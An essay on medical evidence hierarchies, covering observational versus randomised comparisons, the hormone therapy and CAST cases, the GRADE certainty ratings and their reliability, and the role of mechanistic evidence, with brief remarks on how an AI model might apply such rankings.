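Researchers have often tested the ranking by checking whether observational studies and randomised trials of the same treatment agree. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of 34 earlier reviews in the latest Cochrane comparison, *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*. Their ratio of ratios, which is 1 when the two designs agree, was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). If observational studies found that treated patients had 0.80 times the risk of untreated patients, a ratio of 1.08 would mean that the trials found about 0.86 times the risk. Toews and colleagues call this little or no difference, but they rate the certainty as low because many of the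 reviews had weaknesses and the results varied a lot.

An average can hide large errors in both directions, so this result is weaker evidence against the hierarchy than it seems. A method that estimated double the true effect on half of the questions and half the true effect on the rest would be wrong on every question, even though it would be right on average.

Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, compared the two kinds of study on 346 questions about drugs and looked at the spread of the differences as well as the average. They also found no clear difference on average. But on 35% of the questions, one kind of study gave an odds ratio at least twice as favourable as the other. On 38%, the two kinds led to different statistical conclusions, usually because one showed a benefit and the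 other was inconclusive. The two kinds showed statistically clear effects in opposite directions on only four questions.

Many of these gaps are probably due to chance, because half the questions had three or fewer trials. The difference was larger than chance would explain on 16% of the questions, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the designs always agreed. The sample may also understate the disagreement, because it includes only questions where reviewers thought the two kinds of study were similar enough to pool.

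One result from Salcher-Konrad and colleagues goes against finer rankings such as the modified Canadian scheme, which puts controlled trials without randomisation above cohort studies. They found that non-randomised experiments made drugs look about 19% better than randomised trials did, while purely observational studies showed no such bias. This is a subgroup result, so it shouldn't carry too much weight, but it suggests that resembling a trial in most other respects does not always make up for a lack of randomisation.

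Broad comparisons like these mix good observational studies with careless ones. Emulating a particular trial is a fairer test of what observational data can do. Researchers take the trial's entry criteria, find patients in existing records who would have qualified, compare those who started one treatment with those who started the other, and count the same outcomes from the same starting point.

The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 drug trials with US insurance claims. Wang and Schneeweiss report in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* that the team registered each protocol before analysing the outcomes and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. In the emulation of LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, users of the drug had 43% fewer major cardiovascular events before matching and 18% fewer after it, close to the 13% in the trial.

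The correlation between the emulations and the trials was 0.82 overall, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials the team could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. One heart failure drug cut the risk by 20% in its trial but showed no benefit in the insurance data.

The team picked trials that claims data could plausibly emulate, and sorted them into close and less close emulations only afterwards. It knew the results of 30 of the trials in advance. It finished emulating the other two before their results came out, and both emulations agreed with the trials, which is encouraging but only two cases.

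In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gathered 106 such pairs, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation fell to 0.58, but was 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the study copied the trial more closely. Some of the failures had obvious causes. For example, two studies copied trials in which 66% of the patients were men, but used records in which almost 99% were. In *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, Heyard and colleagues traced much of the disagreement within RCT-DUPLICATE to three features that claims data capture badly: treatment that began in hospital, patients having to stop an earlier drug when they entered the trial, and drugs that take a long time to work.

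So much of the disagreement between the designs comes from studies that asked slightly different questions. But a reader who has only an observational study doesn't know whether its result would have matched a trial's.

### Hormone replacement therapy

Hormone replacement therapy is the best-known case in which the designs disagreed. By 1998 researchers could pool many observational studies of the treatment and heart disease. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that, compared with other women, the risk was 0.70 times as high among users of oestrogen alone (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75) and 0.66 times as high among users of oestrogen with progestin. The narrow interval for oestrogen alone accounts only for chance. If healthier women are more likely to choose the drug, adding more studies with that bias narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

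The Women's Health Initiative, a trial that began in 1993, randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to oestrogen with progestin or to a placebo. In 2002, the researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average follow-up of about five years. Women on the hormones had 1.29 times the rate of heart disease and 1.41 times the rate of stroke of women on the placebo. A separate part of the trial tested oestrogen alone until 2004 and found no significant increase in heart disease, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review. Neither part showed the protection that the cohort studies had suggested.

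Confounding probably explains some of the gap. Another possible explanation is that many of the cohort studies compared time on hormones with time off them, which doesn't correspond to any trial one could run. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* describes this mismatch as a commonly cited reason for the gap.

An observational study can mislead if it enrols people who are already taking the drug. Suppose that hormones trigger heart attacks in vulnerable women soon after they start taking them. Of 1,000 women who start, 20 have a heart attack in the first year, compared with 10 in 1,000 who don't. In later years the figures are 8 and 10, because the most vulnerable users have already had theirs. A trial that counts heart attacks from the first pill would reveal the harm. In a study that enrols women who have been taking hormones for a year, the figures would be 8 and 10, and the drug would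 appear to protect the heart.

A third explanation is that both kinds of study were roughly right about different women. Most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already higher, whereas women outside the trial mostly start around menopause to relieve symptoms. Later analyses of the younger women in the trial suggested that they might fare differently, an idea that became known as the timing hypothesis. These analyses are weaker evidence than the main result because the groups are smaller and researchers can search for one in which the harm disappears.

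The hypothesis has still gained support. Swain's *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (2026) reports on a long-term study in which women aged 45 to 59 who took hormones had no higher risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death. In November 2025, the US drug regulator, the FDA, had decided to remove its most prominent warning from these products. The new labels it approved for three hormone patches in October 2026 kept warnings about cardiovascular disease elsewhere in the text, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). An absence of harm in younger women is still much less than the one-third reduction in heart disease that the early studies reported.

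### How much of the ranking survives

The "always" reading is wrong because it requires the worst randomised trial to be stronger evidence than the best observational study. A careful emulation that closely matches a large trial is surely better evidence than a tiny trial that lost a third of its patients. The hormone therapy trial doesn't support this reading either. It correctly overturned the claim of protection, but that didn't make it a reliable guide for women of 50.

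The evidence fits the "typically" reading fairly well. Agreement on average between the two designs doesn't count against it, because an estimate that is unbiased but erratic is still weaker evidence. However, the comparisons can't prove it, because they use trials as the yardstick and so don't show which design was wrong when the two disagree. For about 30% of the questions in Salcher-Konrad and colleagues' sample, the typical trial had a high risk of bias. The case for preferring trials still rests mainly on the argument that random assignment balances factors nobody has measured.

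The broad comparisons provide little evidence about the "ideally" reading, as Jerkert points out, because they include so many studies that were far from ideal. The close emulations are more relevant, and suggest that the gap between the best studies of each kind can be small for some drug questions, at least when researchers have a trial to copy.

### A strict order or a default

Anyone who ranks sources for an AI model has to decide whether the model may ever depart from the ranking. Heston's proposal could work as a strict order, in which a cohort study never outweighs a trial, or as a default with a list of reasons for departing from it.

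For most questions, a default ranking of study designs with written exceptions seems better than a strict ranking. A strict ranking is easier to test, and it is harder to talk a model out of following it. But the best argument for it was that doctors had no time to read the studies, and a model that has the full text can check how many participants dropped out in seconds. If the exceptions to a default aren't written down, the rule depends on what counts as "good reason", as in Anthropic's constitution, and nobody can tell whether the model has followed it.

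The medical hierarchies already contain some possible exceptions. The model could depart from the ranking when an observational effect is too large for confounding to explain, or when a trial was very small or lost many of its patients. The hormone therapy case suggests another exception, for when a trial's participants differ in some important way from the person asking.

The list should also state what follows from each exception, because people can use exceptions to keep a belief they like. In 2003, someone who still believed that hormones protect the heart could have dismissed the trial because the women in it were too old. Their age was a fair reason to be less sure that hormones would harm a woman of 50, but it didn't make the cohort studies any more reliable, so it was not a reason to tell her that hormones would protect her.

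## How GRADE rates a body of evidence

GRADE is a default ranking with written exceptions. Randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low. Raters then move the evidence up or down for listed reasons to reach a final rating of high, moderate, low or very low. They rate all the studies on a question together but give each outcome its own rating, because the same trials may have more reliable data on deaths than on pain.

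The guidance on using GRADE accumulated in many papers over 20 years. Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, describe it as out of date and poorly organised. They introduce Core GRADE, a shorter version that covers the essentials in seven papers and deals only with comparisons between two courses of treatment.

### The question and the claim

*Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) begins with a question that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. "Does warfarin work?" is too vague to rate. If the question is instead "Does warfarin prevent more strokes than aspirin in people over 65 with an irregular heartbeat?", a rater can notice that a trial enrolled only people in their forties.

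The outcomes should include harms, which trials often cover badly. Cochrane notes that trials may report common, minor side effects but not rare ones such as suicide attempts, so reviewers may need non-randomised studies for those. A panel that wants one rating for all the outcomes usually takes the lowest among those critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. If strokes and bleeding are both critical, for example, and the evidence is high quality for strokes but low quality for bleeding, the overall rating is low.

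Raters next choose which claim to rate, a step the 1979 levels lacked. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds. One is zero, for the claim that the treatment has any effect. The other is the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. If the pooled estimate is larger than this difference, raters assess how sure they are that the effect is important. If it is smaller, they assess how sure they are that the treatment makes little or no difference.

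Raters judge the importance of an effect by its absolute size. A drug that halves a risk prevents one event per 100 patients if the risk was 2%, and 20 per 100 patients if it was 40%. *Core GRADE 6* therefore has reviewers apply the relative effect to the baseline risk of patients like those the review question is about.

The minimal important difference should reflect what patients value, but there is often little evidence on that, and reviewers may have to estimate the difference. They can avoid most of this problem by choosing zero as the threshold. But when an estimated effect is very close to zero, they will want to say that the treatment makes little difference, and then they have to decide how small an effect must be to count as little.

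### Reasons to rate down

Not everyone accepts the starting levels. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, the Australian guidance, starts both randomised and non-randomised studies at high. Whatever its starting level, the evidence can lose levels for imprecision, risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias.

Evidence is imprecise if its confidence interval crosses the chosen threshold. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If the claim is that corticosteroids prevent some deaths, the evidence keeps its level because the interval excludes zero. If the claim is that they prevent an important number of deaths, the evidence loses a level when reviewers set the minimum at 10 per 1,000, but not when they set it at 5.

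Raters usually lower certainty by two levels when the confidence interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. For example, a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis found 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. In less obvious cases, Guyatt and colleagues suggest that raters compare possible summaries of the result and take off two levels if "may reduce deaths" seems fairer than "likely reduces deaths".

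Raters can lower the certainty of evidence by one level when small trials show a large effect, even if the confidence interval doesn't cross the threshold, because such effects often fail to replicate. They compare the number of patients in the trials with the number a single well-planned trial would have needed to detect a modest effect, which they may define as a 20% or 25% reduction in relative risk. At a baseline risk of 10%, the usual formula gives about 6,400 patients for a 20% reduction and about 4,000 for a 25% reduction.

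Risk of bias covers faults in how researchers ran a study, such as letting doctors foresee which treatment the next patient would get, or losing track of many patients. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, have raters classify each study as low or high risk, and they show that review teams use different thresholds. One team rated a trial high risk for a single serious fault, another required two out of seven, and a third required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable. They can't be more definite because nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces an actual bias, and they doubt anyone ever will.

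Raters then consider the studies together. If high-risk studies carry most of the weight in the pooled result, raters usually lower the evidence by one level. "Most" can mean more than 65% or at least 55%. If the low-risk studies carry appreciable weight, raters check whether their results match those of the high-risk studies. In another review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day in the low-risk trials and by 4.4 days in the high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. If the two groups had had similar results, the reviewers could have kept all the trials, since the faults would have had little visible effect.

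Sometimes a bias strengthens a conclusion. In trials that added the drug primaquine to malaria treatment, doctors knew which patients were taking it and would have been quicker to blame it for those patients' symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects. An unbiased comparison would have made primaquine look, if anything, better, so the reviewers did not lower their rating of the evidence.

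Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between studies. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging it mainly by eye, from a plot of the results. Raters look at how far apart the estimates are, whether their confidence intervals overlap and whether the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Many reviewers prefer I², the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain, but it can be large merely because every trial is precise.

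For example, 13 trials tested injecting painkillers around the joint after knee replacement, and I² was about 95%. If the claim is only that the injections reduce pain, the evidence keeps its rating, because 12 of the trials favoured them. If the claim is that they reduce pain by an important amount, with the threshold set at 10 points on a 100-point scale, the rating drops one level, because eight trials reach the threshold and five fall short.

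Reviewers who can explain a disagreement rate the groups of patients or treatments separately instead. They are supposed to propose only a few explanations, ideally three or fewer, and to predict in advance which group will benefit more. Core GRADE can be lenient about these requirements. In a review of beta blockers for heart failure, drugs that slowed the heart more also prevented more deaths (P = 0.006). The reviewers had tested 12 hypotheses and had compared different trials rather than patients within a trial. Guyatt and colleagues still rate the finding moderately credible, which is enough to report it. If all 12 hypotheses were false and the tests independent, at least one test would produce a P value of 0.006 or lower about 7% of the time.

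Evidence is indirect if it comes from studies of a different question from the one the raters are trying to answer. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) says that ordinary differences in age or illness seldom justify lowering the rating by a level, because relative effects seldom vary much between groups of patients. Surrogate outcomes are a greater concern in the paper. For example, new treatments for kidney patients may correct calcium and phosphate in the blood, but these measurements predict fractures so poorly that the evidence is rated down two levels. Bone density is a better predictor, so evidence based on it may be rated down only one level.

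The same study can be direct evidence for one decision and indirect evidence for another. A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden invited some of its 84,000 participants to have a colonoscopy. The invitations cut the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, although many people ignored them. That figure is direct evidence for a health ministry deciding whether to send invitations. It is indirect evidence for someone who will certainly have a colonoscopy and wants to know how much the procedure itself reduces the risk. An analysis of the Norwegian participants put that reduction at 45%, but people who turn up may differ from people who don't, so this more direct estimate is also more open to bias.

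Indirect evidence can still be better than direct evidence. Dialysis patients who need a new heart valve can have a mechanical valve or one made of animal tissue. Only the mechanical valve requires long-term blood thinners. Observational studies of these patients gave only very low certainty about some kinds of bleeding, so the reviewers turned to five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients, in which it roughly tripled bleeding. Even after lowering their rating because this evidence was indirect, they had moderate certainty that mechanical valves would cause more bleeding.

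Publication bias is the hardest to judge because raters are guessing about studies they can't see. They can plot each study's result against its precision and look for a gap where small, unfavourable studies should be. The gap may have other causes, and statistical tests for it are unreliable, so Guyatt and colleagues allow only two verdicts, "undetected" and "strongly suspected". They advise suspicion when all the trials are small and most are industry-funded. For example, a review of flavonoids (plant compounds) for haemorrhoids found 11 trials, all with industry sponsors and none with more than 234 participants.

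### Reasons to rate up

Observational evidence can gain one level if the risk ratio is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. GRADE allows this because few confounders are strong enough to produce effects that large. For instance, babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which is enough to gain one level. Evidence that has already lost a level for bias or imprecision doesn't qualify.

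GRADE would not have raised its rating of the early studies of hormone replacement and heart disease for a large effect, because their risk ratios were about 0.7. The rule would have worked well in this case, since the evidence would have stayed at low or fallen further however many women the researchers followed.

Observational evidence can also gain a level if larger doses have larger effects, but confounding can imitate this pattern. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to get pancreatic cancer. Smoking caused this pattern, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee. Raters who suspect such confounding should not rate the evidence up.

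Observational evidence doesn't need these rules when the outcome rarely occurs without the intervention. Spontaneous bowel perforation is very rare in any given month, for example, so researchers can estimate the rate of perforation from colonoscopy without a comparison group. A database of 97,000 outpatients gave a rate of 0.85 per 1,000, and Guyatt and colleagues consider this as reliable as an estimate from a rigorous trial.

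Once raters choose a certainty level, *Core GRADE 2* provides the wording. At high certainty the treatment "has" an important benefit, at moderate certainty it "likely has" one, and at low certainty it "may have" one. At very low certainty, reviewers write that they are very uncertain. Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence. GRADE sets the same standard for reviewers and also specifies which words to use.

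### A worked example

Suppose some trials of a drug give a risk ratio of 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 1.03, and that 100 in 1,000 untreated patients have the event it is meant to prevent. That means 20 fewer events per 1,000 patients with the drug, with an interval from 38 fewer to 3 more. Suppose also that trials at high risk of bias carry 70% of the weight and show larger benefits than the others, and that raters have no concerns about inconsistency, indirectness or publication bias.

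A panel that considers 10 fewer events important would rate its certainty that the drug has an important benefit, because the estimate is 20 fewer. The interval crosses 10 fewer, so the panel takes off one level for imprecision. It doesn't take off a second level for imprecision, because the interval ends at 3 more events, well short of an important harm. But trials at high risk of bias dominate the evidence, and their bias probably exaggerates the benefit, so the panel takes off another level. The certainty of the evidence falls from high to low, and the panel concludes that the drug may have an important benefit.

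Another panel thinks the drug's benefit would matter only if there were at least 50 fewer events. The estimate is 20 fewer, so the panel rates the claim that the drug has little or no benefit. The whole interval lies between 50 fewer and 50 more, so the panel does not lower the rating for imprecision. The bias still exaggerates the benefit, but correcting it would move the estimate further from 50 fewer and strengthen the claim, so the panel does not lower the rating for bias either. It concludes with high certainty that the drug has little or no benefit.

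Both panels have applied the rules correctly. The trials leave real doubt about whether the drug prevents 10 events per 1,000, and almost none about whether it prevents 50. Calling a set of trials "low-certainty evidence" therefore makes little sense without saying which claim the rating applies to. A rule that an AI model should match its confidence to the evidence also needs to specify the claim, because the model can be sure of one claim and unsure of another based on the same trials.

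Two panels that agree on what matters can also reach different conclusions under these rules. Suppose the high-risk trials carry 60% of the weight, and both panels consider 10 fewer events important. A panel that defines "most" as 55% would pool all the trials, as before, and conclude that the drug may have an important benefit. A panel that defines it as 65% would ask whether the low-risk trials disagree with the rest and, if it decided they did, would use only the low-risk trials. Those trials might show 5 fewer events, with an interval from 36 fewer to 42 more. The panel would then rate its certainty that the drug has little or no benefit, and would lower that rating by two levels because the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. It would conclude that the drug may have little to no benefit. Both panels would report low certainty, but their readers would get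 opposite impressions of whether the drug helps.

### Do raters agree?

Studies of agreement usually report kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. If two raters would agree half the time by chance but agree 72% of the time, their kappa is 0.44.

In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers independently rate the evidence in three reviews. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis and 0.18 in one on pain relief for hip fractures. They could not calculate kappa for the third, on shoulder surgery, because one reviewer gave every outcome the same rating, but the pair agreed 58% of the time.

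The reviewers agreed poorly about precision in all three reviews, with kappas of about 0.2. They found it hard to say how large a difference would matter to patients, and reviews seldom state this. They also disagreed about when to use the "very low" rating, which some reserved for questions with no evidence. They agreed much better about consistency in two of the reviews, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.79. But they had relied heavily on I², counting results as inconsistent above 50% and consistent below 20%. Core GRADE now warns against using I² in this way, so part of that agreement came from a shortcut that can give the wrong answer.

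A year later, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, reported much better results. They had 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE working group rate 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Reliability was higher still with three or four raters. Having pairs of raters agree on a joint rating did not improve it further.

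These figures probably overstate the reliability of one person's GRADE rating. They rise with the number of raters almost exactly as the standard formula for averaging predicts, which suggests that 0.66 and 0.72 describe the average of two people's ratings. If so, the reliability of one person's rating is only about 0.5, close to Hartling and colleagues' best result. The participants had also all done training exercises and had already thought about the outcomes once before using GRADE, which may have raised the figures. The improvement over first impressions is still large, since the same formula puts the reliability of one person's first impression below 0.2. So GRADE probably makes raters more consistent, but not consistent enough to rely on a single rater.

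Later studies found similar levels of agreement. *Assessing imprecision in Cochrane systematic reviews* compared review authors' judgements of imprecision with new ones made using the GRADE handbook. The two sets of judgements differed in 30% of the reviews, with a kappa of 0.43. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) tested GRADE on network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. Agreement on the four outcomes ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 on a measure similar to kappa. Assessors took a median of about three to eight hours to rate each network.

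Studies disagree on which judgement is hardest. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, which surveyed earlier reliability studies, reports that imprecision is among the most consistent judgements and indirectness is the hardest. Hartling and colleagues found nearly the reverse in two of their three reviews. The results may depend largely on whether someone has decided how large a difference counts as important before the rating starts.

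### Do higher ratings hold up better?

Raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong. If their ratings are accurate, later trials should seldom overturn high-certainty findings, which can be checked in updated reviews. Researchers compared original Cochrane reviews with their updates, in a sample from 2016 to 2021, and found that high-certainty evidence changed less often than lower-certainty evidence. But effect sizes did not differ systematically between the two.

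The first result mildly supports GRADE. The support would be stronger if a high rating could rise as well as fall, as a moderate one can. The second result is less damaging to GRADE than it looks, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, as in the comparisons of trials with observational studies. The distance between a typical low-certainty estimate and the truth matters more to a patient, but nobody can measure it without knowing the truth.

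Some evidence also suggests that raters give the top rating too easily. Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues found in *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common* that outcomes rated high often carried an increased risk of a chance finding or of a real effect that the trials had missed. That fits with the trouble raters have judging imprecision.

### The objection to the arithmetic

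GRADE treats all subtracted levels as equal, but nobody has shown that a level lost to bias represents as much doubt as one lost to imprecision. The levels also don't correspond to stated probabilities.

If one ignores bias and has no prior opinion about the drug, the interval in the worked example implies a chance of about 82% that the drug prevents at least 10 events per 1,000. The interval for corticosteroids in pneumonia implies a chance of about 95% that they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000. Both intervals cross 10, so GRADE rates both bodies of evidence down one level for imprecision, although the chance of falling short of 10 is more than three times as high in the worked example. If the pneumonia interval had ended at 11 fewer deaths instead of 6, GRADE would not have rated that evidence down.

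Adding up separate deductions can also count one problem twice, because the problems often overlap. When trials disagree, the usual methods of pooling widen the confidence interval, so the same disagreement can lower the rating by one level for inconsistency and another for imprecision. *Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency* tested a way of judging the two together, using the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. This gave the same number of deductions as the separate judgements in 59% of meta-analyses, more in 27% and fewer in 14%. So double counting doesn't seem to make GRADE's ratings too low overall, but judging the two problems together instead of separately changes the rating in about four cases out of ten.

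A more radical alternative is to have software combine the judgements by probability. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* reports on a tool that calculates ratings from raters' answers to a series of specific questions. Raters agreed almost perfectly on the resulting ratings for imprecision and indirectness. But they agreed very little on whether the patients and treatments in the studies matched the review question. The indirectness ratings still matched because the tool gave most of the weight to a different question, whether the studies used surrogate outcomes. Someone had to choose that weight, and a better justification for it would be more valuable than the agreement it produced.

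GRADE's developers reply that they never meant the levels to work as a calculation. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) promises "succinct, transparent, and informative" tables with detailed reasons for each rating, so that readers can see where they disagree. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* treats each concern as a point on a continuum, which softens the jumps between levels. A rater can then say that a concern barely justified a deduction, or that the final rating is near the top of its level. Guyatt and colleagues considered adding more mathematics by having raters model how a change in a surrogate outcome would affect patients, but left it out of Core GRADE because they expected little gain.

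Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions* includes a question from a reviewer who had a single trial, with a handful of events in one group and one in the other, and thought GRADE made the evidence look too certain. Guyatt answered that if a rating conflicts with a rater's intuition, the rater has misapplied GRADE, because ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them. He suggested several ways to reach "very low", such as taking off three levels for imprecision or suspecting that other trials were unpublished. In another answer, he said he would normally take off two levels for a particular confidence interval, but that one level might be right if other deductions had already lowered the rating enough.

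The advice is sensible in the case of the tiny trial, because no list of rules will cover everything and a rater who notices an absurd result should not publish it. But the advice weakens GRADE's claim to transparency. If raters choose the deductions to fit a total they already have in mind, the published reasons don't fully explain how they reached the rating. A reader who rejects one of those reasons can't tell whether the rating would have changed without it.

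It may also give up some of what GRADE gained. In Mustafa and colleagues' study, raters disagreed most in their overall impressions, and going through the domains brought them closer together. A trained rater's impression after going through the domains is probably better than a first impression, but no study here has tested whether it is better than the total it replaces.

A compromise would be to let raters override the total, as long as they record it first and then explain the change. That would suit an AI model too. If two models rated the evidence domain by domain before answering and then disagreed, an auditor could at least find the judgement on which they differed.

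## The place of evidence about mechanisms

Mechanistic evidence is evidence about how a treatment or exposure would produce its effect. It can come from experiments on cells or animals, from scans and autopsies, or from well-tested theory. The Oxford table of 2011 ranks reasoning from mechanisms last, and GRADE gives it no starting level. Doctors had good reason to distrust it, because plausible mechanisms had often led them to treatments that turned out to be useless or deadly. The best-known case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats.

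### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they reasoned that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. Good evidence supported both premises, but nobody had tested whether the drugs reduced sudden deaths.

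The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started with a pilot study of 500 patients in 1982. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the registry record, the pilot was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected deaths. The full trial, CAST, began in 1987 and enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild or no symptoms from them.

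Before randomising anyone, the researchers tried to find one drug among encainide, flecainide and moricizine that suppressed each patient's extra beats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) says that 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (75%) responded. Only these patients were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. This design favoured the theory, because it excluded everyone whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress.

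The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, after an average follow-up of ten months. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarises, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. Other heart problems killed 17 in the drug group and 5 in the placebo group, and the remaining 3 and 5 deaths had other causes.

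Researchers tested moricizine in a second trial, in patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped this trial early too, because more patients were dying on the drug, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

### What a surrogate outcome can hide

The extra beats were a surrogate outcome, measured in place of deaths. Surrogates are tempting because they change quickly and in nearly everyone. A drug's effect on extra beats shows up within days in a few dozen people, whereas CAST needed about 1,500 people to show an effect on deaths.

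A surrogate can mislead because it is only a sign of the underlying disease. If a damaged heart causes both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, suppressing the beats won't prevent the deaths. A surrogate can also mislead because the drug affects the real outcome in some other way. That must have happened in CAST, since otherwise the drug and placebo groups would have died at about the same rate. Suppressing the beats may still have done some good, but less than the harm the drugs did.

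Extra beats did predict death, so a surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. The change in the surrogate also has to capture all or nearly all of the drug's effect on the outcome, and the only direct way to check this is to run trials that measure both. Even then, a new drug may have a side effect that the drugs in those trials lacked.

### Why plausible mechanisms fail

CAST is one of many such cases. Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts because they thought a baby lying on its back could choke on vomit. In *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (2018), Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues estimate that this advice led to tens of thousands of cot deaths. They also describe dalcetrapib, a drug that improved patients' cholesterol ratio but did not significantly change their risk of heart disease in a randomised trial.

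*The EBM+ movement* (Wilde, 2023) gives two explanations for this bad record. People find a story about a mechanism compelling, so they stop looking for evidence once they have heard it. Knowledge of the body is also nearly always incomplete, so a treatment may set off an unforeseen process that cancels the expected benefit. A randomised trial avoids both problems because it measures the net effect, whatever the processes behind it.

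The philosopher Jeremy Howick, who has collected many of these failures, would still accept mechanistic reasoning on two conditions. The chain from treatment to outcome must have no gaps, and the reasoning must allow for mechanisms being complex and working only some of the time. The argument for the heart drugs met neither condition. It did not establish that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, and it did not account for safety data from 1980 and 1985 that had already linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, particularly in people with heart disease.

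Howick's conditions are sensible, but very few arguments from mechanism alone would meet them. Showing that no unknown process interferes is much harder than checking that each known link has evidence.

### The Russo–Williamson thesis

Other philosophers think medicine overreacted. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2013), Clarke, Gillies and colleagues argue that evidence of mechanisms should complement evidence of correlation instead of ranking below it. They build on the work of Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who argued in 2007 that to establish that A causes B, one normally has to establish both that the two are correlated and that a mechanism linking them can account for the correlation.

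The argument for the thesis starts from the point that a correlation between A and B can have many explanations, including confounding, bias and chance. Only in the causal explanation does A bring about B through some process. Showing that such a process exists, and that it is strong enough to produce the correlation, therefore helps considerably to rule out the other explanations.

On this view, the two kinds of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses. Laboratory work can show that a correlation isn't just due to confounding, but it can't rule out that something in the body cancels the effect. A trial can show the net effect. Clarke and colleagues compare the combination to reinforced concrete, in which the concrete resists compression and the steel resists tension.

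Howick objects that doctors have rightly accepted many treatments on the strength of clinical studies alone. Defenders reply that the thesis requires only that some mechanism exists, not that anyone knows what it is. If several large, well-run trials find a big effect and no other explanation is plausible, the trials themselves establish that there is a mechanism.

This reply saves the thesis but weakens it somewhat. When the trials are that good, the thesis requires only what a careful reader of trials would already require. It matters more when trials are small, conflicting or impossible, or when they enrolled a different kind of patient.

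Doctors can also use evidence about mechanisms to identify who a drug will harm. About 5% of people who took the HIV drug abacavir had a severe and sometimes life-threatening reaction, and doctors couldn't predict which patients were at risk. Because the reaction resembled other drug reactions that involve a particular set of immune genes, researchers examined those genes and found that it occurred in people with one variant. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing the drug, and the reaction has become much rarer. Researchers would not have found that gene from a trial that reported only abacavir's average effect.

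### Grading a mechanism

Parkkinen and colleagues distinguish between reasoning from a mechanism and evaluating the evidence for it. They attribute the failures to reasoning that nobody had checked, and they propose a procedure called EBM+ for checking it.

Reviewers first write down the specific mechanism they have in mind, link by link, and search for studies of each link. They then ask three things about those studies:

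- **Methods.** Do scientists understand how the method works and how it goes wrong? Does the animal or cell culture resemble humans in the relevant way?
- **Implementation.** Did the researchers guard against the errors typical of that method?
- **Results.** Do independent methods agree, do similar studies agree, and does the mechanism still work when conditions vary?

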